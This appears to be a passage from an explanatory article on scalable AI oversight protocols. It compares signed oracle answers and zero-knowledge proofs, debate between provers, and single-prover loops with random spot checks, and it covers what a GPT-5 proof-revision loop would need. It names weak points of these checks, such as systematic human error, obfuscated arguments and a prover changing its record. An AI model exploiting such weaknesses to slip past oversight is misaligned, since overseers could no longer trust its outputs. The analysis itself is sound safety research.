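*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) adds a digital signature to each of the oracle's answers. A prover can then show that it has genuine answers to all the questions, and the computation does not have to be robust. However, the verifier has to trust whoever holds the signing key. The method also saves effort for the verifier but not for the expert, who has to answer every question and sign each answer. In the other protocols, a language model can predict most of the human judgments, and people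 have to confirm only a few.

Signatures also make zero knowledge possible. Chiesa and colleagues prove that with an ordinary oracle, zero knowledge is impossible for some computations, both with one prover and in debates. In their example, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test, but the verifier can't order the test without learning what the molecule is.

### What a language-model loop would have to add

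Both approaches start from a written procedure that fixes which questions go to the oracle and how the answers determine the result. Le Duc and Liberti's loop has no such procedure, because GPT-5 judges each proof as a whole. A designer would have to break that judgment into small questions and decide whose answers count. If GPT-5's own answers count, the procedure can guarantee at most that GPT-5 would have accepted the proof after going through every question. If an expert's answers count, the guarantee is only as reliable as the expert. In a post for the UK institute, Irving describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate. The single-prover protocols have the same weakness, because their robustness covers a few wrong answers but not a mistake that people make on most of the questions.

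A revision loop would also need a separate judge to become a debate, because one agent now both looks for flaws and decides whether to accept. In a debate, the critic would be a second prover, trained to win by finding real flaws, and a person or a reliable program would settle the one step in dispute. Prover–Verifier Deliberation would need the same change, since Haiku chooses which sub-claim to challenge and then judges the reply. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK institute, adds that debate still needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies.

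A single-prover loop would need a robust procedure, a record that the prover can't change once the checks begin, and spot checks chosen at random rather than by a model judging what looks doubtful. Once the language model has answered the oracle questions, ordinary software can do the algebra, including computing the checksums, and run the rest of the prover's side.

Mathematical proofs don't fit this design. A single false step can ruin a 200-step proof, so ε would have to be below 1/200, and the verifier would need more than 400 spot checks to check only 200 steps. The design suits questions that people settle by weighing many separate judgments, such as whether most of a large literature supports a treatment. Chen, Kalai and Xi have not yet tried it on a real task. They also leave open what to do when nobody can write down the procedure, which may usually be the case when people ask a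 model to do something they don't know how to do themselves.
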